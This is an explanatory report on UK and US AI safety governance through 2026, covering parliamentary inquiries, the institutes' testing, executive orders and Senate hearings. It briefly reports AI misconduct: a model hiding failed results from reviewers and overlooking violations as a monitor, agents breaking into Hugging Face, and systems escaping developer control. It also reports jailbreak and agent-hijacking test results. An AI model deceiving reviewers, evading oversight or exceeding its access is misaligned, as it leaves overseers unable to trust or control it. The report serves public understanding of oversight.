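At the hearing on 13 October, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the MPs about the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before hearing from the institute and senior officials. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne, the chair, said that the companies were in disarray over what rules they needed, and that officials had admitted the government had "still not decided how or when it will act". This is his account of what the officials said, but it is consistent with the wording of the day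 before, where most of the verbs were "explore", "consider" and "look at".

The cyber bill was the nearest thing to AI legislation in progress. It would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and managed IT providers. Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face heavier fines for breaking the rules. Changes like those ministers suggested in October could extend the regime to AI incidents and loss of control. But the bill is designed mainly to protect the organisations that attackers target. Reporting an AI-enabled attack within a day would help a hospital prepare for the next one, but the model's developer would still be free to release it untested. Parliament had not passed the bill by the end of November.

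### *Guardrails for growth*

Byrne's committee published its report on 18 November, five weeks after the hearing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had found ten gaps in the British framework:

1. No definition of which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. No statutory power to obtain access to models.
3. No independent verification of developers' safety claims.
4. Too little control over training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release.
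5. No requirement to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. No compulsory reporting of incidents.
7. No power to restrict or halt a deployment.
8. Too few safeguards for irreversible release, such as publishing a model's weights.
9. Inadequate rules on liability and redress.
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers.

The institute can help with several of these gaps, but it cannot close any of them alone. For instance, it could advise on where a risk becomes unacceptable, but the MPs insist that a government accountable to Parliament should make that decision. It tests models that companies choose to show it. The fourth gap is the hardest to close voluntarily, because a model can cause trouble inside a company, as OpenAI's agents did in July, well before the company offers it to outside testers.

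The MPs thought one law would not be enough, so they proposed five approaches that would work together: targeted legislation on known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. They also conceded part of the ministers' argument, agreeing that most leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, and that models with public weights are hard to control after release. With the report, they issued a call for evidence on how Britain might secure a global convention in 2027, when it would hold the G20 presidency.

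In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the MPs and peers of the Joint Committee on Human Rights concentrated on harms that AI was already causing, including sexualised deepfakes, unfair profiling of prisoners, and face recognition in public places. They found the law patchy and confused, with many regulators and none to coordinate them. They also objected that developers could pass legal liability to the often weaker organisations that use their systems. An institute that tests frontier models for hacking and loss of control can do little about most of these problems, and a statute based on its work could leave these harms unaddressed.

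### The letter of 29 November

The institute's directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on Sunday 29 November that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives two of their figures. AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding their shares. These figures show how much work companies are handing over to AI, but are less informative about how much faster the research goes as a result.

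The directors also wrote that there were "no known methods" for making sure a model always behaves as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that present techniques would work on more capable systems. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods. The danger was that if AI systems did more of the development, progress could accelerate while people became less able to monitor it.

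The institute's work on GPT-6.2 Astra found that the model hid failed results from reviewers. As a reviewer, it overlooked known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it checked, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought (a model's written reasoning). A company that relied on such a model to supervise others would miss many violations. The model also suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs, so its test results may not predict how it behaves outside tests.

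De Zoete and Burnikell described the extent of the acceleration as "highly uncertain", including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Their main judgment was that "capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", which they prefaced with "We believe, though remain highly uncertain". They gave no date or probability for this in these passages.

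The next day, Burnham read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, the group of Commons select committee chairs that questions the prime minister. The transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) shows that he included the passages' caveats. He was slightly less cautious in his own words, when he told the MPs that recursive self-improvement appeared to have come "a lot closer in recent months". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, used stronger language and referred to "a dangerous tipping point".

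He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for Britain's G20 presidency. It would rest on four principles. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the companies. AI should serve good purposes and be kept from bad actors. The institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and offer its expertise to other countries.

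### What was announced and what became law

Most of the autumn's measures were plans, money or changes inside government. The table shows how they stood in the first week of December.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Cabinet committee on AI | Announced on 30 November; needs no legislation |
| £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils | In the Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review |
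| New international standards | Institute to publish details before the Miami meeting |
| Manchester Compact | Proposal for the G20 in 2027 |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Before Parliament, not yet law |
| Amendment on government services | Promised on 30 November; would commit ministers to a review |
| Reporting of AI near misses | Under consideration since October |
| Legal duty to have models tested before release | Reynolds rejected it on 6 December |

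The promised amendment would only commit the government to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover government departments. None of the measures puts the institute on a statutory footing or requires companies to give it access to their models. The compact also imposes no obligations yet, because Burnham was describing principles for other governments to discuss, and they had not agreed to any.

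### What moved the prime minister

The letter probably put on paper what the institute's directors had already been telling Burnham, in a form he could publish. His request that they publish it supports this reading. The letter arrived on a Sunday and he acted on the Monday, but a government does not normally devise a cabinet committee and a diplomatic campaign overnight. Burnham had said in September that AI would be at the top of his G20 agenda, and he told the MPs he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. His office also mentioned conversations with the institute over the preceding days. If this is right, the letter's use was partly symbolic, because it served to justify decisions already in preparation, though the advice behind it may well have shaped those decisions.

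Other causes are easier to match with particular measures. The summer's incidents account for most of what ministers did in September and October. Narayan built his statement around them, and the plans for near-miss reporting and for emergencies involving AI agents follow directly from what had gone wrong. One of the incidents was the institute's own, so the institute influenced policy through its failure as well as its advice.

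The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits, came in the week before Burnham's appearance. He said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, although investigators were still examining it. He also told the MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. In response, he ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences, and promised the amendment on government services. He would very likely have taken these steps without any letter about self-improving AI.

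The attack doesn't explain the compact well, though, because the compact deals with control over the most advanced systems. Burnham's talks with company heads explain it better. On Saturday 28 November, the day before the letter, he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and asked how worried they were about the pace of progress. He told the Liaison Committee that some people in the companies thought governments needed to intervene. Executives know things about unreleased models that the institute may not. They also have an interest in how governments intervene, and an international agreement burdens them less in the short term than a British inspector with a right of entry.

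Byrne told Burnham that the four principles echoed the committee's report. The two do overlap on incident reporting and independent checks, but both ideas had already appeared in the government's October announcement, before the report was published. Burnham's omissions matter more for judging the committee's influence. His principles contain no statutory right of access, no power to halt a deployment, no liability rules and no protection for whistleblowers. The committee's call for evidence on a global convention may have encouraged the compact, but Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, had asked for a multinational treaty in September, and Burnham's plans for the G20 were under way by then.

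Burnham said his intervention had come from the conversations with the companies, from the institute and from talks with other leaders, and he praised Sunak for creating the institute. A politician's account of his own reasons is not conclusive, but this one is consistent with the change in official language. Neither Narayan's September statement nor the October press release mentioned recursive self-improvement, but at the end of November the prime minister explained the term to Parliament and treated it as a matter for heads of government. The institute probably deserves part of the credit, as do the companies and the researchers who had been arguing about it in public for weeks. Its effect on the law was much smaller. A week later, his business secretary ruled out the legal duty that would have secured the institute's access.

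### Who should hold the powers

If Parliament did create such a duty, the quickest option would be to let the institute enforce it, because it already has the staff and the tests. But companies may be warier of a tester that can punish them, an objection the Centre for Future Generations raised about the EU's AI Office. The institute's scientists would also have to spend time building legal cases. If the institute stays out of enforcement, it can publish an uncertain finding, as its directors did in November, without having to defend it in court.

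A separate regulator would give a public body the power to act on test results while largely preserving the testers' relations with developers. It could also set rules for testing, which the institute's July incident shows are needed, and it could be more independent of the industry where many of the institute's staff used to work. But the regulator would still need the institute's results, and companies might become more cautious with the testers once they knew the regulator would receive them. Confidentiality rules could reduce this caution but not remove it, because the regulator would need to see at least some of the findings to act on them.

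Officials fear that the institute could lose its early access to American models even if a separate body regulated AI, Constantin reports, citing The Guardian. Byrne answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That would give companies that want British customers a reason to cooperate, but it would do less about models that developers use only internally or whose weights anyone can download from abroad. Shortly before Reynolds's interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, called in a speech for testing before release to become the norm. Governments could pursue this together, which would reduce the risk to any one of them. Voluntary testing did not protect the institute's access in September, even though Britain had no AI law to object to.

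## The US institute from AISI to CAISSI

The US institute has had three names and at least four heads since late 2023. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and several let the institute test their models before release. Like its British counterpart, which has far more money, it has no power to stop a release. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told it to stop publishing its reviews.

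### Founding inside NIST

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Within days his commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an institute to help carry it out, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). She placed it in NIST, a respected technical agency within her department. NIST does not regulate AI companies, so the institute started with no authority over the firms it would test.

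The institute depended on a presidential order and a Commerce Department decision, so the new administration was able to redirect it in 2025 without approval from Congress.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer (U.S. Commerce Department, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). In May 2024 NIST published the institute's strategy, which was based on the idea that people will benefit from AI only if it is safe, and that making it safe requires science. The institute set up a presence in the San Francisco area, near many AI developers. By the first anniversary of Biden's order, an AI safety consortium had about 280 members, according to the Commerce Department. The institute receives $10 million a year.

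The institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. These gave it access to unreleased models, two of which it tested jointly with the UK institute that year. The agreements were voluntary, and both companies have since updated theirs.

### Three mandates

Raimondo's announcement contained the institute's original mandate. On 3 June 2025, her successor under President Trump, Howard Lutnick, replaced that mandate and renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The institute is now called CAISSI, and its current mandate is on its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*.

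| Subject | 2023 | June 2025 (CAISI) | 2026 (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Lead the government's work on AI safety and trust | Serve as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research | Same as 2025 |
| Standards | Standards for safety, security and testing | Guidelines on security; help for industry with voluntary standards | Same, without naming a particular NIST laboratory |
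| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Dropped | Still absent |
| Testing | Test environments where researchers can study new risks and known effects | Unclassified tests for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons | Same as 2025 |
| Foreign AI | Not mentioned | Assess rivals' abilities, the adoption of foreign systems, and hidden threats such as backdoors | Same as 2025 |
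| Other agencies | Coordinate across government | Develop and run tests with defence, energy, homeland security, science policy and intelligence bodies | Same as 2025 |
| Other countries | Align work with allied institutes, including the British one | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology; ensure US dominance of international standards | Same as 2025 |
| Outside partners | Universities, industry, governments and civil society | Private developers and evaluators | Same as 2025 |

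The important break came in 2025, when Lutnick removed the word "safety" from the institute's name. The word appears in none of the six clauses of his mandate. He complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute lost its work on authenticating AI-generated content, which means proving where an image or text came from. It gained the job of assessing America's rivals, along with a diplomatic job. The diplomatic job fits awkwardly with neutral measurement, because a body that must secure American dominance has an interest in finding American models superior.

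Much of the testing continued, however. The institute stayed in NIST, still relied on voluntary agreements and still examined whether models could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". The risks he named were only examples, so the mandate does not forbid work on loss of control over AI, though that risk is harder to demonstrate in advance.

Observers disagreed about how much the new name meant. *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) described a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and international competition. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie's response for the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the change continued the institute's core mission. The text of the mandate fits Carvao's description better,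 although the tests that followed were closer to what MacKenzie described.

The 2026 mandate is nearly identical to the 2025 one, with "AI" replaced by "SI", for "super intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that Trump had ordered the executive branch to make this change in terminology, which probably explains the institute's third name. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, but the institute has received no new task concerning such systems.

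### Tests of Chinese models

The institute's most detailed public work since 2025 concerns Chinese AI. In September 2025 it compared three models from the developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the American models did better on most of them, with the largest gaps in security. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions that attackers had planted to divert them from a user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords.

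In December, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. It also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026 and GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), that summer.

| Model | Results published | Comparison with American models | Another finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | Best US model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January |
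| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | Behind GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks | Agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | About eight months behind | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months before it | Never refused to help in ten tasks of building software exploits |

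The institute estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ (CAISI, 2026). The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If ability and difficulty are equal, the probability is 50%. Staff fit these values to thousands of results, put the models on one scale and look for an earlier American model of similar ability. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

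DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. The institute found a larger gap, partly because it used tests DeepSeek had not seen. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The institute had also committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, whereas a company can choose the benchmarks on which its model looks best.

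The reports also contain findings that do not fit Lutnick's message. When the first DeepSeek evaluation came out, he claimed that "American AI dominates", and the institute had found an American model that performed similarly and cost 35% less. Seven months later, it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than its American rival on most benchmarks. It also reported that no publicly known hijacking attack had worked on GLM-5.2. These findings are some evidence that the institute's mandate has not dictated its measurements, although the decision to study Chinese models in such detail is political.

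CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused when testers asked it to develop an exploit step by step without stating a harmful purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. Because Z.ai publishes the model's weights, a user could run it on private hardware and remove the safeguards altogether. GLM-5.2 was less capable than the American models in a test of turning known flaws in Google's Chrome browser engine into attacks. It completed 21% of the possible steps, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview.

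The institute's other publications are about how to test and build systems. During the Biden administration, NIST released the institute's first draft guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce risks. More recently, the institute asked for public comment on how to deploy AI agents securely and published research on cheating in agent tests, a problem the UK institute has also encountered.

### New agreements in May 2026

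On 5 May 2026 the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. With OpenAI and Anthropic, that made five leading American developers whose models it could examine before release. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

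Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, as they do in Britain. Specialists from other agencies may join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the institute convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. This goes beyond the institute's mandate to lead unclassified evaluations, so security agencies would presumably lead the classified ones.

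These arrangements gave the institute more access than one would expect from its budget. But the public had seen few of the 40 evaluations, so most of its work on American models was confidential before anyone ordered a halt.

### The executive order of June 2026

In April, before the May agreements, the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, to direct the institute and pushed him out after four days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST then became acting director.

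Meanwhile, after Anthropic restricted Mythos, White House officials began to consider reviews of new models. Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying that he disliked "certain aspects". Calls from technology leaders, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, had reportedly influenced him (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days for a review.

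The order Trump signed on 2 June allows the government up to 30 days of early access to a model, though companies may decline. The law firm Taft describes the process in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Agencies create a classified test of hacking ability and decide what score makes a system a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government early access, and help choose the trusted partners that will receive the model before other customers. The government cannot use the order to require a licence or permission to release a model. In Taft's summary, the 30 days end at the release to trusted partners, but in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026), they end at the broader release.

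The order gave NIST, the institute's parent, a secondary role. It was one of several agencies given 60 days to act, along with the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA would administer the classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The White House also denied overseeing AI models, saying that such "government overreach" would harm free speech and innovation, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare nevertheless regards the order and a national security memorandum of 6 June as a shift towards caution.

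On 9 June, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal's unnamed sources expected testing inside government to continue. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger institute the week before.

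Three days later, on 12 June, the government showed that it could stop a model without the institute. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that controls sensitive exports, restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for customers worldwide. According to *Coleman's AI Policy Update* (Coleman, 2026), Amazon had reportedly told officials how users could get round the safeguards. The White House then began to review models case by case, before it had finished the voluntary process.

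### A testing framework nobody outside could read

The administration completed the framework in early August. On 4 August it described the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, and told them it would not publish the document. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the secrecy "baffling", according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). He saw no way for secret, voluntary rules to govern such an important technology.

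The UK institute also keeps its test tasks secret, with good reason. But a government can do this and still explain who sets the threshold, how long a review lasts and what happens afterwards. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation called the document a rulebook and objected that "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work".

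Some opponents of regulation also disliked the plan. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called it "de facto" licensing behind closed doors. Companies outside the meeting might not volunteer for a review they knew little about, according to the news site Semafor. This worry grew when officials considered extending the framework to models with public weights. Theresa Payton, who was chief information officer in the Bush White House, said that nobody clearly understood what would get a model into trouble (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*).

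In August members of Congress also began to ask why the institute's reports had stopped. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for related documents under freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director still declined to hand over key documents later.

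### Self-policing and the report of 8 November

In September, after reports that AI systems had escaped their developers' control, Trump asked the leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under another voluntary arrangement, a safety pact. ABC News noted that his administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. The institute would be an obvious choice to do the monitoring because it already has agreements and tests, but nobody had publicly given it the job.

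Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force the week after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. It would coordinate federal policy and relations with industry. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former officials who asked to remain anonymous, reported that officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If they are right, the institute is still formally part of Commerce but also answers to the White House, and outsiders cannot see what instructions pass between the two.

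### Why the GLM-5.2 assessment still appeared

The reported halt does not fit easily with NIST's release of the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, more than five weeks later. CAISI completed the assessment on 8 July, also after the reported halt (CAISI, 2026).

The most likely explanation is that the halt applied only to reviews of American models, or at least to those that companies had submitted for testing. According to NIST's account of the first DeepSeek evaluation, Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directs the institute to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, so officials could stop the other reports without contradicting the plan. GLM-5.2 was also already available for anyone to download, so the institute was not revealing secrets that a company had shared about an unreleased system.

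Press descriptions of the halt are broader than this. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described an instruction to stop reports on "leading AI models", with no exception for foreign ones. The assessment also included scores for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which the institute had tested with some safeguards off, so officials were willing to release some results for American models, at least for comparison. They may have approved the assessment as an exception, or relaxed the pause and then tightened it again. The pause order is not public, so its exact scope is uncertain.

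The Associated Press wrote in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research. This is consistent with the July release if the institute published nothing afterwards, and in the autumn its renamed web page still featured GLM-5.2 under its latest news. The public can still read the existing evaluations of Chinese models, the guidance and the research on testing methods, but not the institute's full reviews of new American models, the classified benchmarks or the rules of the framework. For information on specific American models, people have to rely on the developers' safety documents and on outside testers such as the UK institute.

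### Influence on companies and on Washington

Five leading developers give the institute access, and all of them signed or updated their agreements under an administration that had promised not to burden them. This shows that they find it useful, and OpenAI has lobbied for it to receive more money and support. But companies may simply prefer a familiar technical body to a regulator or to several agencies with different demands, so their support does not show that they act on its findings.

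There is less evidence than in Britain that the institute's work changed products. NIST names "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements, but its May announcement gives no example of a flaw that the institute found and a company fixed. Companies may have made many such fixes privately. The clearest intervention against a company in 2026, the restrictions on Anthropic's models, reportedly started with a warning from Amazon. The institute works with the export bureau, among other bodies, so institute staff may have given advice, but no public evidence connects the institute's tests to the decision.

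The institute's example partly shaped the executive order. By June 2026 the institute had been testing unreleased models for well over a year, and the order made a similar arrangement government-wide policy. The officials who complained of duplication evidently saw the resemblance. But the alarm over Mythos better explains the order's timing, and pressure from industry probably explains why the final version was milder than the draft. Despite its experience, the institute did not gain control of the new process. The NSA received the benchmarks, and Cairncross's office helped to silence the institute. The institute probably influenced the order by having made testing before release seem practical and normal.

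The institute may have more influence on federal security agencies, because it brings their experts together and gives them access to models they might not otherwise obtain. A cyber or weapons specialist who takes part in a test can use what they learn without waiting for a published report. Yet the agencies might have built their own programmes anyway, and the NSA has classified knowledge and facilities that the institute lacks. It is unclear whether the institute taught these agencies how to test models or only gave them access.

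### Closer to the White House

Critics of the move towards the White House fear that political appointees may alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. They have reason to worry, because in 2026 one director lasted four days, officials close to the president reportedly stopped the reports, and the government then withheld the testing rules. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such powerful institutions. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants frontier AI to be overseen under a civilian-led federal framework.

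The institute was never fully independent, however. A cabinet secretary could rewrite its mandate by press release, and no statute protected its director or its right to publish. Supporters of the move argue that closeness to the president could bring prominence and perhaps more funding. This is plausible, because a small office in a standards agency can easily lose arguments with the Treasury and the NSA, and its warnings are more likely to affect a decision if they reach the White House quickly. The interruption of the UK institute's access in September also suggests that companies take the White House's voluntary requests seriously.

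So far, more evidence supports the critics' reading. The institute's loss of its public voice is well documented, while the hoped-for gain in money and rank has not yet happened. In early November it still had $10 million a year and no permanent director. More influence inside government could make up for some of the secrecy if the institute's tests began to delay releases or change the rules, but outsiders would struggle to find out whether they had.

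## Hearings, forums and advisory boards in Washington

A statute could have protected the US institute from much of what happened to it in 2026, but Congress never passed one. From May 2023, members questioned the heads of the leading AI companies, met experts behind closed doors and published two bipartisan reports, but by early December 2026 they had passed no law that required developers to test frontier models or allowed anyone to stop a release.

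### The hearings of May and July 2023

On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard testimony from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer of IBM, and Gary Marcus, emeritus professor of psychology at New York University. The chair, Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a speech that ChatGPT had written and software had read in a copy of his voice.

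The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), shows that Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capability. According to the law firm Crowell, a new agency would issue the licences. A company would have to satisfy the agency before releasing a model, whereas ordinary liability law applies only after someone has been harmed. Marcus wanted independent scientists to examine models before wide release, in something like a clinical trial. Associated Press (2023) reported that both men preferred an international regulator.

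Montgomery disagreed. She asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with a machine, and assess the impact of high-risk systems. Her approach would suit a bank that screens borrowers with a model, but it fits less well with a model that can break into computer networks, because the danger arises before any customer has chosen a use for it. Licensing would favor large companies like OpenAI, which can afford the paperwork more easily than small rivals. Even so, senators from both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported the idea of a federal AI agency at the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

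On 25 July the subcommittee heard Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It was the Judiciary Committee's fifth hearing on AI that year, according to Crowell's *The Future is Here* (2023). Amodei focused on the danger that AI could help many more people misuse biology. He recommended mandatory testing and auditing of powerful models, and more public funding for research on how to measure them. Bengio called for national and international rules and for research into countermeasures.

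In his written testimony, Russell described his field as the problem of keeping power over entities more powerful than people (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). At the hearing he proposed that regulators recall systems that break the rules, and that developers build in a kill switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three years later, no federal law required such a switch.

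| Witness | Main proposal | Federal position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Licences and compulsory tests for the most capable models | No law; a pending bill would require approval before release |
| Marcus | Access for independent scientists before release | No law; government testers have access by agreement |
| Montgomery | Rules for risky uses of AI | No general law |
| Amodei | Compulsory testing; money for measurement | Voluntary testing by a small institute |
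| Bengio | National and international rules; research on countermeasures | No regulator |
| Russell | Recall of systems that break the rules; kill switch | No law |

### Two bills that came out of the hearings

Blumenthal told the July hearing that earlier witnesses had wanted to keep AI outside Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. "Based on that feedback", he said, he and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, had introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. The witnesses probably confirmed an opinion Blumenthal already held, because in May, before any of them had spoken, he had called Section 230 a past mistake and said that AI companies should be liable for harm. Hawley tried to pass the bill without a recorded vote in December 2023, but the Republican Ted Cruz objected, and the bill lapsed with that Congress.

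The witnesses more plausibly influenced Blumenthal on licensing. His opening statement in May called for testing, disclosure, access for researchers and limits on some uses, but did not mention an agency or licences. By July he had "come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency", and he listed licensing first among his possible rules, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024). That September he and Hawley published a legislative framework that included licensing and an independent oversight body. Colleagues who favoured an agency may also have persuaded him, but they argued for it at the same hearing as the witnesses.

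In September 2025 the two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have required developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill did not become law. Hawley had already complained in July 2023 of much talk about the big technology companies and "absolutely zero movement" towards a vote in the full Senate. The hearings had influenced the two senators who ran them, but party leaders decide which bills the Senate votes on.

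### Nine closed forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were wrong for AI because they revolve around senators' questions. He and three other senators, the Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds and the Democrat Martin Heinrich, held nine AI Insight Forums from September to December 2023, all closed to the press and the public. VentureBeat quoted Schumer as saying that experts would talk to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen".

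More than 60 senators attended the first forum on 13 September, along with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Altman and the heads of Google and Microsoft, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023). The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* also lists Deb Raji, an expert on auditing algorithms, and Liz Shuler, the president of the trade union federation AFL-CIO, among the participants. Fortune (2023) wrongly reported that every invited guest was a powerful technology executive. Attendance by senators fell by about two-thirds at the second forum, which drew about 20 senators and 60 staff, according to VentureBeat.

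The complaint about company influence is stronger for the forum on national security. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* lists 21 guests, including two from civil society groups and one from a union. Most of the others represented technology or defence. Many of the guests had a commercial interest in the topics, which included competition with China, procurement and faster adoption of military AI.

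Some senators disliked the format. "I'm a U.S. senator and I don't get to ask questions," Elizabeth Warren told Raw Story after the first forum. Hawley dismissed the union leaders and academics as decoration for a gathering of the rich. Rounds replied that the guests were competitors with different views, and Young challenged the critics to name anyone missing from the list, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*.

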